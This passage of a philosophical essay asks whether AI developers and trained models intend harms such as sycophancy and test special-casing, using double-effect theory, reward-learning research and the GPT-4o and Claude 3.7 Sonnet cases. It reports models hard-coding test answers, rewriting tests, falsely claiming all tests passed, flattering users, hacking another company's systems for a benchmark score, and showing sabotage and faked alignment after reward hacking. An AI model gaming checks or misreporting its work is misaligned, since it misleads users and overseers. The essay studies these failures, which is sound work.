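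### Only a pass, and not a fake?

A defender of the agent could accept all of this and still say that it intended only to pass the tests, and that faking the solution was a side effect.

Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the classic example is Philippa Foot's, quoted in *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993). A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping a party of explorers behind him as floodwater rises. The explorers have a stick of dynamite. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to say that they wanted only to blow the man into small pieces, not to kill him. But she admitted that it is difficult to say when a harm is so close to someone's aim that it counts as part of that aim.

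Jonathan Bennett raised the same difficulty about Terror Bomber, who needs the civilians only to *seem* dead until the war is over. If they came back to life afterwards, his plan would have worked just as well.

The counterfactual test doesn't solve this problem, because it also counts only the outcomes that the agent's plan depends on, which is why it classed the code's failure on other inputs as a side effect. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, warns that the traditional doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive" if we define intended means so narrowly. Some philosophers accept a narrow definition anyway. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the doctrine describes Lawrence Masek's attempt to defend it on that basis by separating side effects that motivate the agent from those that do not. The current edition says that no clear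 resolution has emerged.

Warren Quinn replied in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989) by asking whether the agent deliberately involves someone in something to serve a purpose, and whether that involvement harms them, instead of whether the agent intended the harm itself. The explorers need to blast the man out of the way, and the blast kills him, so they harm him through what Quinn calls direct agency, whether or not they also intended his death. Strategic Bomber has no use for the children in the school, so he harms them through indirect agency. Quinn thinks indirect agency is easier to justify because direct agency treats the victim as available for one's own purposes.

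In Pruss's (2020) narrower version of Quinn's idea, the intended effect must itself be a harm, and the agent must foresee that it will lead to the victim's death. This version would count against a doctor who crushes a fetus's skull to save the mother and claims to have intended only the crushing.

On Quinn's approach, how we judge special-casing depends on whether the programmer is useful to the agent. If a script sets the reward, she is not, and her position is like that of the children next to the munitions plant. If her approval sets the reward, the agent needs her to accept the code, and her acceptance puts the code into the hotel's booking system. We can then no longer excuse the agent by saying that it wanted her approval and not her loss. Pruss's version would give the same result if we extended it from death to lesser harms, since being misled is already a small harm. The hotel's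 guests are different, because the agent did not need them for anything.

Fischer and colleagues object that Quinn's distinction puts the wrong people in the same category as Terror Bomber. In their example, Jack wants to ask Mary out at the library without Sam there, so he sends Sam away with a made-up story about music at a coffeehouse. A drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Jack used Sam for his own purposes and Sam died as a result, but Jack hardly belongs in that category.

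Quinn could reply that the harm must come from the exact feature of Sam's involvement that Jack needed. Jack needed Sam out of the library and did not need him on that particular road. But this reply brings back the problem of closeness, because Terror Bomber would then escape as well. He needed people to seem dead and did not need them to die.

The programmer has a stronger case than Sam on either reading. She suffers the loss because she trusted the code, and the agent needed her to trust it. An agent that knows the code is wrong can also foresee that kind of loss, whereas Jack could not have foreseen the accident.

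The narrow defence also works less well for faked code than for bombing. The claim that Terror Bomber needed people only to seem dead partly separates his intention from their deaths, but anyone who says the agent needed its code only to seem correct admits that it was making a fake. The line that returns 28 for 1900 only matches a test, and cutting the compressed data short only made it small enough to pass.

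If the agent was trained with automatic tests, its defender can also fairly say that it needed only a score from a script, and that nothing *seems* correct to a script. This defense fails when a person or another model has to find the code convincing.

### The comparison with sycophancy

The case for intention is stronger here than it was for sycophancy, at least for the fake itself. A chatbot that repeats a user's false claim may simply have treated the claim as evidence. It is much harder to explain how an agent trying to work out the length of February could arrive at a list of tested years. Models also cheated at games more when it was harder to win honestly, as we would expect if they were trying to win, whereas user claims shifted models' answers by a similar amount whether or not the user would see the answers. Games are only a rough guide to programming, though, and the evidence about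 coding agents' reasoning comes mostly from small models.

The case for an intention to mislead a *person* is no stronger for coding agents than for chatbots, and it is weaker when a script sets the reward. A chatbot trained on users' ratings is scored by the people it might mislead, whereas a coding agent scored by a script can get full marks without convincing anyone that its solution works. That changes when developers add human or AI reviewers to catch test-gaming, because an agent that games the tests is then rewarded only if it convinces the reviewer.

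## Does the reward signal settle what was intended?

The reward signal alone doesn't establish what a trained system intends, or what people intended when they chose the reward. The verdicts on the chatbot and the coding agent relied on the assumption that a trained system pursues its reward. If that were always true, developers could learn what a system intends by looking up what they rewarded.

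### A chain of human choices

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (PNAS, 2026), Hilbert makes the strongest case that intention extends from the objective to the output. He argues that a machine-learning system cannot learn anything until a person has chosen an objective for it. This holds even for "unsupervised" learning, in which nobody labels the data, because a researcher still decides what the system should optimise. Other people then make further choices, which he sorts into five layers. The last column of the table applies these layers to the special-cased `february_days`.

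| Layer | Who acts | What they decide | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | Investors and developers | What training rewards | Rewarding passed tests |
| 1. Training and alignment | Developers | The data, the model's design and the feedback | Leaving cheats among the example solutions |
| 2. Deployment | The company offering the product | Instructions, safeguards and audience | Selling the agent without a check for special-casing |
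| 3. Use | The user | The prompt | Supplying only three tests |
| 4. Duty of care | Users and operators | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | Never trying a fourth year |

On this view, an AI system's output combines many people's intentions. Hilbert uses "goal" for what the objective encodes, and "intention" only for the human act of choosing that goal and standing behind it. Gervais and Nay are less strict, accepting that intention "may no longer be exclusively human as a matter of law".

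Hilbert holds some people more responsible than others, and compares developers to a manufacturer of dice. In this comparison, a language model is a die with an astronomical number of sides, and its developers set the odds. Someone who makes a one-sided die knows which face will land up, so the result is purposeful. The maker of a fair six-sided die chooses the odds but no particular roll, and is at most reckless or negligent about a harmful one. Suppose that rolling the same number five times in a row causes damage. Hilbert puts the chance at 0.01 per cent, which is right for one chosen number; for any number it is about 0.08 per cent. Either way, he thinks a clear warning might shift responsibility from the maker to the user.

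He traces even unexpected behaviour, such as test-gaming and goal misgeneralisation, to human intentions interacting with a training environment. He argues that when surprising behaviour serves a goal that a person supplied, this "deepens" responsibility for the goal. In one of his examples, an operator told an agent only to score well on a security benchmark, with its safety controls switched off. The agent broke into another company's systems to raise its score.

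### Choosing an objective and intending its results

Hilbert concedes that people rarely intend the harmful output. They intend the choice they make at their own layer, and that choice may not include the harm. He gives the example of a healthcare algorithm whose designers used past costs as a stand-in for patients' needs, which biased access to care against Black patients. He blames the choice of measure, not malice. The designers intended to predict costs, and tracing the bias to that decision does not show that they intended the bias.

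The counterfactual test has a similar result for coding agents. Even if some special-casing were certain to happen whatever the developers rewarded, they would still have a reason to reward passed tests, because they want the genuine solutions that also pass. So they can intend to reward passed tests without intending every way of passing them.

Hilbert also quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it nonsense to deny intending the means you take to your chosen end. But the means the developers take to get a competent programmer is rewarding passed tests. Special-casing is a way of earning that reward, and it does nothing to produce a competent programmer.

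His claim that responsibility deepens is also hard to reconcile with another part of the same article, where he accepts that emergence and unforeseeability weaken responsibility. The two statements are consistent if the particular trick was a surprise but the kind of trick was not. A developer might never predict a list of three years, yet still expect some agents to pass tests without solving the task. Responsibility then deepens because of what the developer could foresee, not because anyone intended the trick.

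The die analogy is also weak here because developers, unlike a maker of dice, don't know the odds in advance. They set a model's odds through training and have to test the model to find out what they are.

### What raters intend

Raters who compare a chatbot's answers are even further from intending sycophancy. Hilbert suggests a useful question for attributing conduct to someone: "Under what description was it intentional?" A rater intentionally picks the second answer. She may pick it as the clearer answer, the kinder one or the true one, but she doesn't intentionally reward flattery under any of those descriptions. If she shares the user's misconception, she rewards a false answer while trying to reward an accurate one.

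The hardest case is a rater who knows that the user is wrong and still prefers the answer that supports him. She intends to reward support and can see that this answer leaves him mistaken. But she is judging one conversation, so it doesn't follow that she wants a future chatbot to agree with millions of people who are wrong. She may not even know how developers will use her choice.

The reward signal also combines many such choices, and the result can favour something no rater meant to favour. Suppose three raters each prefer an answer that agrees with the user, one for its layout, another for its detail and the third for its warmth. The reward model is trained on their choices but not their reasons. If agreement is the only feature the winning answers share, it best predicts which answers win, so the reward model may score agreement highly although nobody chose an answer for agreeing. More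 varied comparisons could separate these features, but developers have to collect them.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this loss of information as compression. Training reduces varied, context-dependent human judgements to one number, so very different behaviour, such as giving a valid proof or a fabricated argument, can receive the same score. We therefore can't tell from the score which of the raters' reasons it reflects, let alone find in it an intention that none of them had.

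### Reward as a cause of behaviour

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues against inferring what the *system* is after from its reward. On his account, reward changes a system during training by making particular actions more likely in particular situations, and so "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". This can happen without the agent wanting reward or even having any idea of it.

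Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to the reward, such as recognising and carrying rubbish. If the robot later works out what the button does, Turner sees no reason for it to try to seize the button, because its training has strengthened an interest in rubbish rather than in the button.

Turner argues that training that favours agents that earn a lot of reward does not necessarily favour agents that want reward, because it equally favours whatever reliably accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects.

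The difference between learning from reward and pursuing it is clearest after training stops. *Two notions of a goal* points out that an agent with a training cut-off stops learning once it is deployed and only chooses actions. If a coding agent still special-cases tests after deployment, the reward explains how it acquired the habit, but there may be no reward left for it to pursue.

Turner was writing about only one family of training methods, and said that he had not yet analysed systems that start as pretrained language models. Such a model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders, so feedback training might strengthen an existing tendency to take them into account. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the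 writer Gwern maintains that reward *is* the target for a broad range of training methods.

Special-casing doesn't prove Turner wrong, because he calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. An agent that lists three years may care about passing tests and not about the reward that follows. A better objection comes from a commenter on Turner's later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, who argues that the "task" such models try to complete is closer to the reward than to what people intended, since tampering with the tests can count as completing it.

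### One reward, three goals

A coding agent might have learned to solve the task, to pass the tests or to satisfy the grader (whoever or whatever assigns the score). Suppose the task is to implement a calendar rule, and the training tests cover hundreds of years, so writing the rule is easier than listing the answers. All three goals then lead to the same program and the same full marks. The table shows how they could later lead to different behavior.

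| Situation | Solve the task | Pass the tests | Satisfy the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, with hundreds of years tested | Calendar rule | Calendar rule | Calendar rule |
| Three years tested, and a script gives the score | Calendar rule | Perhaps a list of three years | Perhaps a list of three years |
| Three years tested, and a reviewer reads the code | Calendar rule | Perhaps a list of three years | Calendar rule, or a list that looks like one |
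| A faulty test demands 29 days for 1900 | Calendar rule, which fails the test | 29 days for 1900 | 29 days for 1900, if the grader trusts the test |
| No tests and no grader | Calendar rule | No reason to prefer the rule | No reason to prefer the rule |

Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* analyses a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. According to the essay, rival theories of AI motivation, from a desire for reward to an almost arbitrary long-term goal, share an important justification, which is that an AI with any of these motivations could behave in ways that training rewards highly.

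Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under one than the other. Full marks in the first row are equally likely under all three goals, so they don't change the goals' relative odds. In the second row, a list of three years would be strong evidence against "solve the task" but would not distinguish between the other two goals. The reward history is therefore most informative when training included situations where the candidate goals led to different actions.

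Even if we knew that a system was pursuing its reward, we might not know how. In another example, the user of Ward and colleagues' video recommender watches any video that matches his taste or is addictive. A helpful policy that follows his taste and a manipulative one that always shows addictive videos earn the same maximum reward. Both aim to get him to watch, but only the manipulative one does so by exploiting his weakness for addictive material. The doctrine of double effect depends on this difference in means, which we can't infer from the reward.

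### The agent that ran past the coin

The standard example of a gap between reward and learned goal is an agent that kept running to a coin's old location in a simple video game called CoinRun. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it to cross levels full of enemies and obstacles. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports an independent replication.

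A success rate alone would not have shown this, because an agent that runs right will often hit a coin by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent still collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not because it had some interest in coins.

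Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable to find out whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. It reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. But the part of the agent that predicts future reward gave its highest values to positions at the wall. Training on one reward had given two parts of the agent different substitutes for the coin. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) reports signs that the internal state of such an agent does not represent the coin at all.

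During training, the agent repeatedly collected the coin, which was the only thing that earned reward. But an agent whose goal was to move right would still have run right if the coin had been guaranteed in advance. By the counterfactual test, collecting the coin was therefore a side effect of moving right for such an agent, even though it was the purpose of the reward.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent became much better at pursuing the coin when it was placed at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. Hilbert could fairly say that somebody chose those levels, but a developer who always put the coin on the right for convenience would not have intended to produce an agent that ignores coins.

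The analogy with sycophancy and test-gaming is limited. As Langosco and colleagues note, an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly when circumstances change. Flattery and special-casing can score well, so developers can't blame them on an agent's failure to learn what it was rewarded for. CoinRun shows only that we can't tell from an agent's high rewards which goal it was pursuing.

### What else models learn from gaming tests

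Language models also respond differently to the same reward. In Khalifa and colleagues' numbers game, even the models that learned to cheat did so in different ways. Qwen2.5-3B, which went straight into feedback training, always changed the target number. The larger Qwen2.5-7B, which had first imitated examples that included some cheating, rewrote the test almost every time.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) varied that starting point by giving two models different character training, one based on assigned rules and the other on rules grounded in values. Both then went through training that rewarded gaming. Afterwards, on a benchmark whose tests conflict with the instructions, the first model gamed 52 per cent of tasks and the second 13 per cent. After ordinary coding training, the second gamed more, at 6.4 per cent against 0.5 per cent for the first. On a different benchmark, both gamed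 37 per cent of tasks after the training that rewarded gaming, so the effect of the character training depended on the benchmark.

Training on exploits may also teach some models a skill they use on request and others something closer to a habit. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes models that researchers fine-tuned on one set of exploits and then tested on others. Qwen models used the new exploits more often only when explicitly asked to, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used them more often whether or not anyone asked.

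A model that learns to take shortcuts on one task can start taking them on others. In a 2024 Anthropic study, Denison and colleagues found that training on sycophancy and similar shortcuts sometimes led models to tamper with their own reward. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, which would help explain how one shortcut leads to others.

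MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported a broader effect in 2025. They trained models in coding environments from the company's own production work. According to *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, models that learned to game these tasks also engaged in sabotage, cooperated with malicious actors and pretended to share their developers' aims. Three remedies worked: preventing the gaming, giving the models more varied safety training, and telling them during training that the gaming was allowed, which is known as inoculation prompting.

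Inoculation prompting is the most revealing of the three, because the model still games the tests and is still rewarded for it. A child whose grandfather asks her to cheat at cards as part of the game learns something different from a child who cheats and gets away with it. Similarly, a model that games tests against its instructions may learn to break rules to succeed, while one that has permission may learn only to do as it is told. This explanation is plausible but unproven, but the difference in later behaviour is enough to show that two models can earn the same reward in the same way and still learn different things.

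Replications in 2026 suggest that test-gaming leads to wider misconduct less regularly than the Anthropic result implied. Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment in *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (2026) because they could not tell whether the result depended on Anthropic's private models and training. They trained open models from two families, with between 7 and 120 billion parameters, on programming-contest problems. The models consistently learned to game the tests, but the wider misconduct was inconsistent. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment*, models given only feedback training gamed tests without showing the more serious behaviour.

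Giving permission is not fully reliable either, since Anthropic found in separate work that longer training sometimes weakened its benefit. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misconduct until particular triggers appear in the context, so a model may pass the usual checks and still misbehave elsewhere. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents did not prevent gaming from leading to wider misconduct.

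Most of this research concerns coding, but *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* covers both test-gaming and sycophancy. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in a coding environment where it could overwrite the tests and in medical conversations that partly rewarded sycophancy. They compared penalties for detected gaming with inoculation prompting, and the best interventions performed about as well as training in an environment that could not be gamed. This result is encouraging for developers, but a model that stops flattering patients may have learned to care about accuracy or only to avoid what the detector catches.

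### What remains of the chain

Hilbert's argument is stronger as an account of responsibility than of intention. He says people can be liable for an output that nobody specifically intended if their deliberate decisions made that *category* of output a foreseeable risk and they chose to take that risk. This requires only a chain of choices, for which there is good evidence. Somebody decided to reward passed tests, to keep the cheating examples or to leave a line of permission out of the training prompt, and each decision can change what a model does.

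Hilbert supports the point with results from a child-safety benchmark. On emotional grooming and manipulation, GPT-4o scored 8 per cent for safety, GPT-5.2 scored 90 and the later GPT-5.4 scored 77, while xAI's Grok 4 scored zero. Hilbert, who has given expert evidence in litigation over AI, concludes that these failures are commercial choices rather than unavoidable features of the technology. The range of scores suggests that developers can prevent many of these failures, but it does not show that any company chose its low score. The fall from 90 to 77 could have been an accident of retraining.

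Hilbert's account also works when nobody can tell what a system was aiming for. The hotel's losses trace back to the same human decisions whether the agent was trying to pass the tests, trying to satisfy its grader or only following a learned habit. The account is also fairer to raters, because each contributed only a few judgements, while the developers decided whom to ask, how to combine the answers and how hard to train on the result. Hilbert grades each person's responsibility by how specific their aim was and by what they knew or should have known.

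## Did the developers foresee the harm, and does calling it unintended excuse them?

Outsiders rarely learn what developers knew before a release. In 2025, though, OpenAI explained how it came to release a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and Anthropic disclosed that one of its models wrote code that handled particular tests as special cases. Both companies had reasons to describe their own conduct favorably, so their admissions are probably the most reliable parts of their accounts.

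### The GPT-4o update

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

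A new signal can weaken an old one if a model is trained to raise a weighted total of the two. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction one point above an agreeing answer, and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favour the agreeing answer by two points. If the primary signal has 90 per cent of the weight and the ratings have the rest, the correction leads by 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7 points. If the primary signal's share falls to 60 per cent, the agreeing answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2 points. OpenAI's posts do not give the real weights.

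The company reviewed the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check before launch | What it covered or found |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations of ability and behaviour | Generally good results, but no evaluation tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health |
| Hands-on testing by expert staff | Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
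| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the update | These users seemed to like it |

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the company's Model Spec, its published guide to how its models should behave, discourages it. The company's researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but launch reviews did not yet include this work. The testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

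OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold the update because of the testers' unease alone. It chose to launch because users in the A/B test had responded well. The rollout began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. They changed its standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering people, the updated model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI concluded that launching the update had been "the wrong call".

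### Double effect applied to the launch

In a shorter post after the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said that desirable qualities such as being supportive "can have unintended side effects". It is plausible that OpenAI didn't intend the harm, since nothing in either post suggests that anyone aimed to mislead users or make them angrier. Releasing an update isn't wrong in itself. But the doctrine of double effect also requires that the harm was not a means to the benefit, and that the benefit was great enough to justify the harm.

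The launch falls well short of the second requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Peter Cataldo's list of what to consider when weighing a harm: how bad it is, how much it depends on the act, how closely it follows, how certain it is and how strong a duty the agent has to prevent it. A sycophantic answer might do one user no harm but encourage another to leave a job or stop a treatment. OpenAI had about 500 million weekly users, so if one in 10,000 acted on bad encouragement, that would be 50,000 people. The benefit was an improvement to a chatbot that already worked.

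OpenAI could not say how likely the harm was because it hadn't measured sycophancy. It weighed the approval of a small group of users against the unease of a few experts, rather than the benefits of the update against the harm of flattery. Strategic Bomber, by contrast, knows about the school and has worried about how many people will die.

The Encyclopedia's entry also treats a patient's consent as part of what justifies risky pain relief for the dying, and in dangerous surgery the patient who bears the risk may also benefit. ChatGPT's users had no chance to consent, since OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. A person quarrelling with a user would bear some of the risk without benefiting.

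### Was the agreement a means?

Calling the sycophancy a side effect is harder to defend if users liked the update partly because it agreed with them. In that case, the sycophancy helped produce the approval that persuaded OpenAI to launch the update.

Suppose users gave a thumbs-up to 70 per cent of the answers they rated from the old version and 74 per cent from the new one, and that one point of this lead came from more recent information and three from agreement. To apply the counterfactual test, we imagine that the old version agreed with users just as much, which reduces the new version's lead to one point. The agreement was a side effect if OpenAI would still have launched with that lead, but essential to the decision if it needed a larger one. OpenAI didn't report in its posts how large the lead was or what produced it, so outsiders can't settle this.

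The answer also depends on why OpenAI wanted users' approval. If it took approval as evidence that the update was better, flattery made that evidence unreliable, and the sycophancy misled OpenAI as well as its users. If it wanted approval because pleased users come back and pay, flattery would serve that aim as well as accuracy would. OpenAI probably had both reasons. Its A/B tests measure usage patterns as well as ratings, but it also wrote that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly.

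Even if agreement did produce the approval, OpenAI did not intend agreement as a means to approval unless people there believed it was having that effect. Suppose a café owner adds a new soup to the menu because customers preferred it in a trial. They preferred it because the cook had doubled the salt, but the owner doesn't know that, so she doesn't intend to sell salty soup. If she finds out and keeps the recipe for the sake of sales, she does intend to sell salty soup.

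By OpenAI's account, the company was in the same position as the owner before she found out. It knew that GPT-4o might be sycophantic, but nobody had identified sycophancy as the reason for the good A/B results. The public record therefore does not show that OpenAI intended the model's agreement with users at launch. Internal messages would change that conclusion if they showed that someone had recognised the cause and valued it.

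Some philosophers would say it matters less than it seems whether agreement was technically a means. The Encyclopedia's entry describes a view, associated with T. M. Scanlon, that an agent's intentions do not determine whether an act is permissible but can show what was wrong with the agent's reasoning. On that view, OpenAI's mistake was to give users' approval more weight than it deserved, and the mistake is the same either way.

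### What OpenAI knew before and after

Under the Model Penal Code, knowing that an act will cause harm requires practical certainty, and there is no evidence that OpenAI had it before the launch. That leaves recklessness and negligence. The case for recklessness rests on the testers' warning and on the earlier discussions, which show that staff were aware of the general risk. But OpenAI can say that nobody connected the warning with sycophancy, so nobody consciously disregarded the danger of this particular update. Negligence is therefore the safer verdict, because a company that had listed sycophancy as a fault should have tested for it.

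After the rollback, OpenAI could no longer use that defence. It now knew that thumbs-up data can favour agreeable answers and that an A/B test can make a sycophantic model look good. If it had released another update on the same evidence, it would have knowingly taken the risk. The company promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when A/B results are good. Its earlier promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction is less reassuring, because people may stay satisfied with a model that flatters them. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants were more inclined to return to the sycophantic model.

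GPT-4o remained in use and later became the subject of lawsuits. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model as known for a people-pleasing style and reports that OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. OpenAI (2026) explained that some users had wanted more time to move their work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Business customers could use it in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and software developers kept access.

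Restoring GPT-4o comes closer to choosing an agreeable style to win approval, because by then OpenAI knew what these users liked. But the users had asked for warmth, which isn't the same as agreement with false claims, and the faulty April update had been withdrawn long before. If OpenAI offered warmth as a benefit and accepted some extra sycophancy with it, the sycophancy was a foreseen side effect that the company had to weigh against that benefit. OpenAI's announcement does not mention doing so.

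### What Anthropic knew about special-casing

Before launch, Anthropic knew more about its model's fault than OpenAI knew about its own. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and the model's safety report, called a system card, includes a section on "Excessive Focus on Passing Tests". The model occasionally returned the values the tests expected or changed the tests, typically after several attempts at a general solution had failed. Anthropic traced this to reward hacking during feedback training. User testing had missed the behaviour because it was infrequent in normal use, but automated classifiers found it in training transcripts. Anthropic applied "partial mitigations" and released the model.

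The card gave no rate for special-casing. Three months later, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave several rates, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet for comparison. Anthropic measured some on difficult coding problems that had reasonable solutions, and others on tasks it had made impossible, for instance by putting a bug in a test. The table shows the percentage of attempts that gamed the tests.

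| Model | Difficult problems, judged by a classifier | Difficult problems, judged by hidden tests | Impossible tasks | Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to hard-code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44 | 23 | 78 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9 | 13 | 51 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 12 | 51 | 7 |

The improvement on the difficult problems is probably overstated, because Anthropic picked problems on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to game the tests. The impossible tasks are a fairer comparison in this respect, but we can learn little from them about how the models behave in ordinary work.

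In one of those tasks, a faulty test expected 0.152621 for an integral whose correct value is about 0.8427. The user said to avoid hard-coding and to report any incorrect test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned 0.152621 for that case anyway, said that all the tests had passed, and described its special cases as a way to "ensure compatibility". Claude Opus 4, given the same instructions, told the user that the test was wrong.

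Anthropic continued to test for the problem. Its *System Cards* for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 both cover reward hacking. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview followed in April 2026, and *Section 4a*, a set of outside notes on it, lists how often the models gamed impossible coding problems. Mythos Preview gamed 37.5 per cent of them, or 20 per cent when instructed not to. Opus 4.6 gamed 45 per cent, or 37.5 per cent with the instruction. These may not be the same problems as in 2025, so the figures do not show a trend over the whole period, but they do show that the failure persisted.

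### Does disclosure change the grade of fault?

Anthropic published the fault, so it can't claim that it didn't know. It is practically certain that some programmers will receive fake solutions, though any one programmer is unlikely to. Suppose a model special-cases in one coding session out of every 1,000. A programmer then has only a 0.1 per cent chance of receiving a fake solution in a given session, but over 10,000 sessions we should expect about ten cases, and the chance of having none is about one in 22,000.

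Being practically certain that a product will harm some people can't be enough for serious blame. A car manufacturer is practically certain that some of its customers will die in crashes, but we don't regard it as a killer if its cars are useful and it has taken proper care over their safety. Special-casing also isn't harmful yet when it occurs, because the programmer may notice it before anyone relies on the code.

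A published rate makes the foresight more exact, but only for the conditions of the test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed the tests in 54 per cent of cases in one of Anthropic's training environments and 4 per cent in another, and its rate on the impossible tasks was 80 per cent. A programmer could not tell from these figures how often it would happen in her own work. Published rates can also be wrong. Anthropic later corrected the rate for Claude Opus 4 with the added instruction from 5 per cent to 19 per cent. One benefit of publishing is that customers who had relied on the first figure could learn that it was too low.

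Disclosing a risk can count against a company as proof that it knew, but it also makes harm less likely, because customers who read the warning can check the code. If we judged fault by awareness alone, Anthropic would be more at fault than OpenAI because it looked for the problem and found it, and a company could reduce its fault by testing less. So we also have to consider what each company did about the risk.

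### The duty to reduce a foreseen harm

Walzer's amendment to double effect applies here because it requires people to accept some risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce a harm they foresee. A bomber pilot might fly lower to aim better, even though this puts him in more danger. The Encyclopedia's entry compares this with the customary rules of war, which require all feasible precautions and, unless circumstances prevent it, an effective advance warning to civilians. The entry notes that the usual two-pilot example includes no duty to warn.

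The table compares what the two companies did.

| Precaution | GPT-4o update | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the fault before launch | No evaluation for sycophancy | Classifiers found special-casing in training |
| Reduce it before launch | No specific remedy reported | Partial mitigations in training |
| Warn users | No advance announcement | A section in the system card, with advice |
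| Repair it after launch | Changed instructions within days, then restored the old version | Lower rates in the next models, three months later |

OpenAI could have taken precautions with little effort. Sharma and colleagues had published tests for sycophancy in 2023, including simply asking a model whether it is sure. The company could have run such tests, spent a few more days investigating the testers' unease, or released the other changes without the new reward signal. The last option would have meant giving up some of the benefit, as Walzer's amendment requires.

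Anthropic already considered sycophancy worth monitoring before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out two months before the GPT-4o update. According to the model's system card, classifiers searched its written reasoning in 9,833 conversations and flagged sycophancy in 0.01 per cent, or about one conversation. This is weak evidence that the model was not sycophantic, because the card also reports that the model often failed to mention hints that had influenced its answers.

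Once OpenAI recognised the problem, it acted quickly and gave up the update's benefits to stop the harm. This largely satisfies Walzer's amendment from that point on. It does not make up for the missing test, since people had already received the bad advice.

Anthropic did more before launch, but its precautions relied heavily on customers. It advised them to ask explicitly for general solutions and to watch for repeated editing and testing of a single file, comments about particular tests and unexpected changes to test files. A programmer who wants a simple function is unlikely to read a long safety report first. On the impossible tasks, the kind of instruction Anthropic had recommended made no difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The advice may still have helped with easier tasks, and Anthropic may not have known its limits when the model launched in February.

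Anthropic adopted better remedies for its next models. It improved its monitoring, made its training environments harder to exploit, aligned their instructions with what the reward favoured, and tested for gaming throughout training. It could probably have done some of this earlier if it had accepted a delay. Anthropic also wrote later that the tendency was especially pronounced in Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared with its predecessor. Customers worried about special-casing could therefore have used the older model, but Anthropic did not tell them this in the February card. Whether the company gave up enough depends on how long a proper repair would have taken, and it has not disclosed that.

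### The developers' best defence

Developers have to decide even when their evidence conflicts. OpenAI had good test results and satisfied users, but some experts had vague misgivings. If every vague objection could stop a launch, few improvements would reach users.

But the experts' unease was stronger evidence than the favourable A/B test. Suppose a favourable test is 80 per cent likely whether an update is better or merely flatters people. The result then doesn't help distinguish the two. Suppose also that experts feel something is off 20 per cent of the time with a better update and 60 per cent of the time with a flattering one. Their unease then triples the odds of flattery, however vaguely they express it. OpenAI later wrote that the testers had picked up on a blind spot in its other measures. When Poolside's benchmark score jumped over a weekend, the company looked for a fault that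 could explain the rise and found one.

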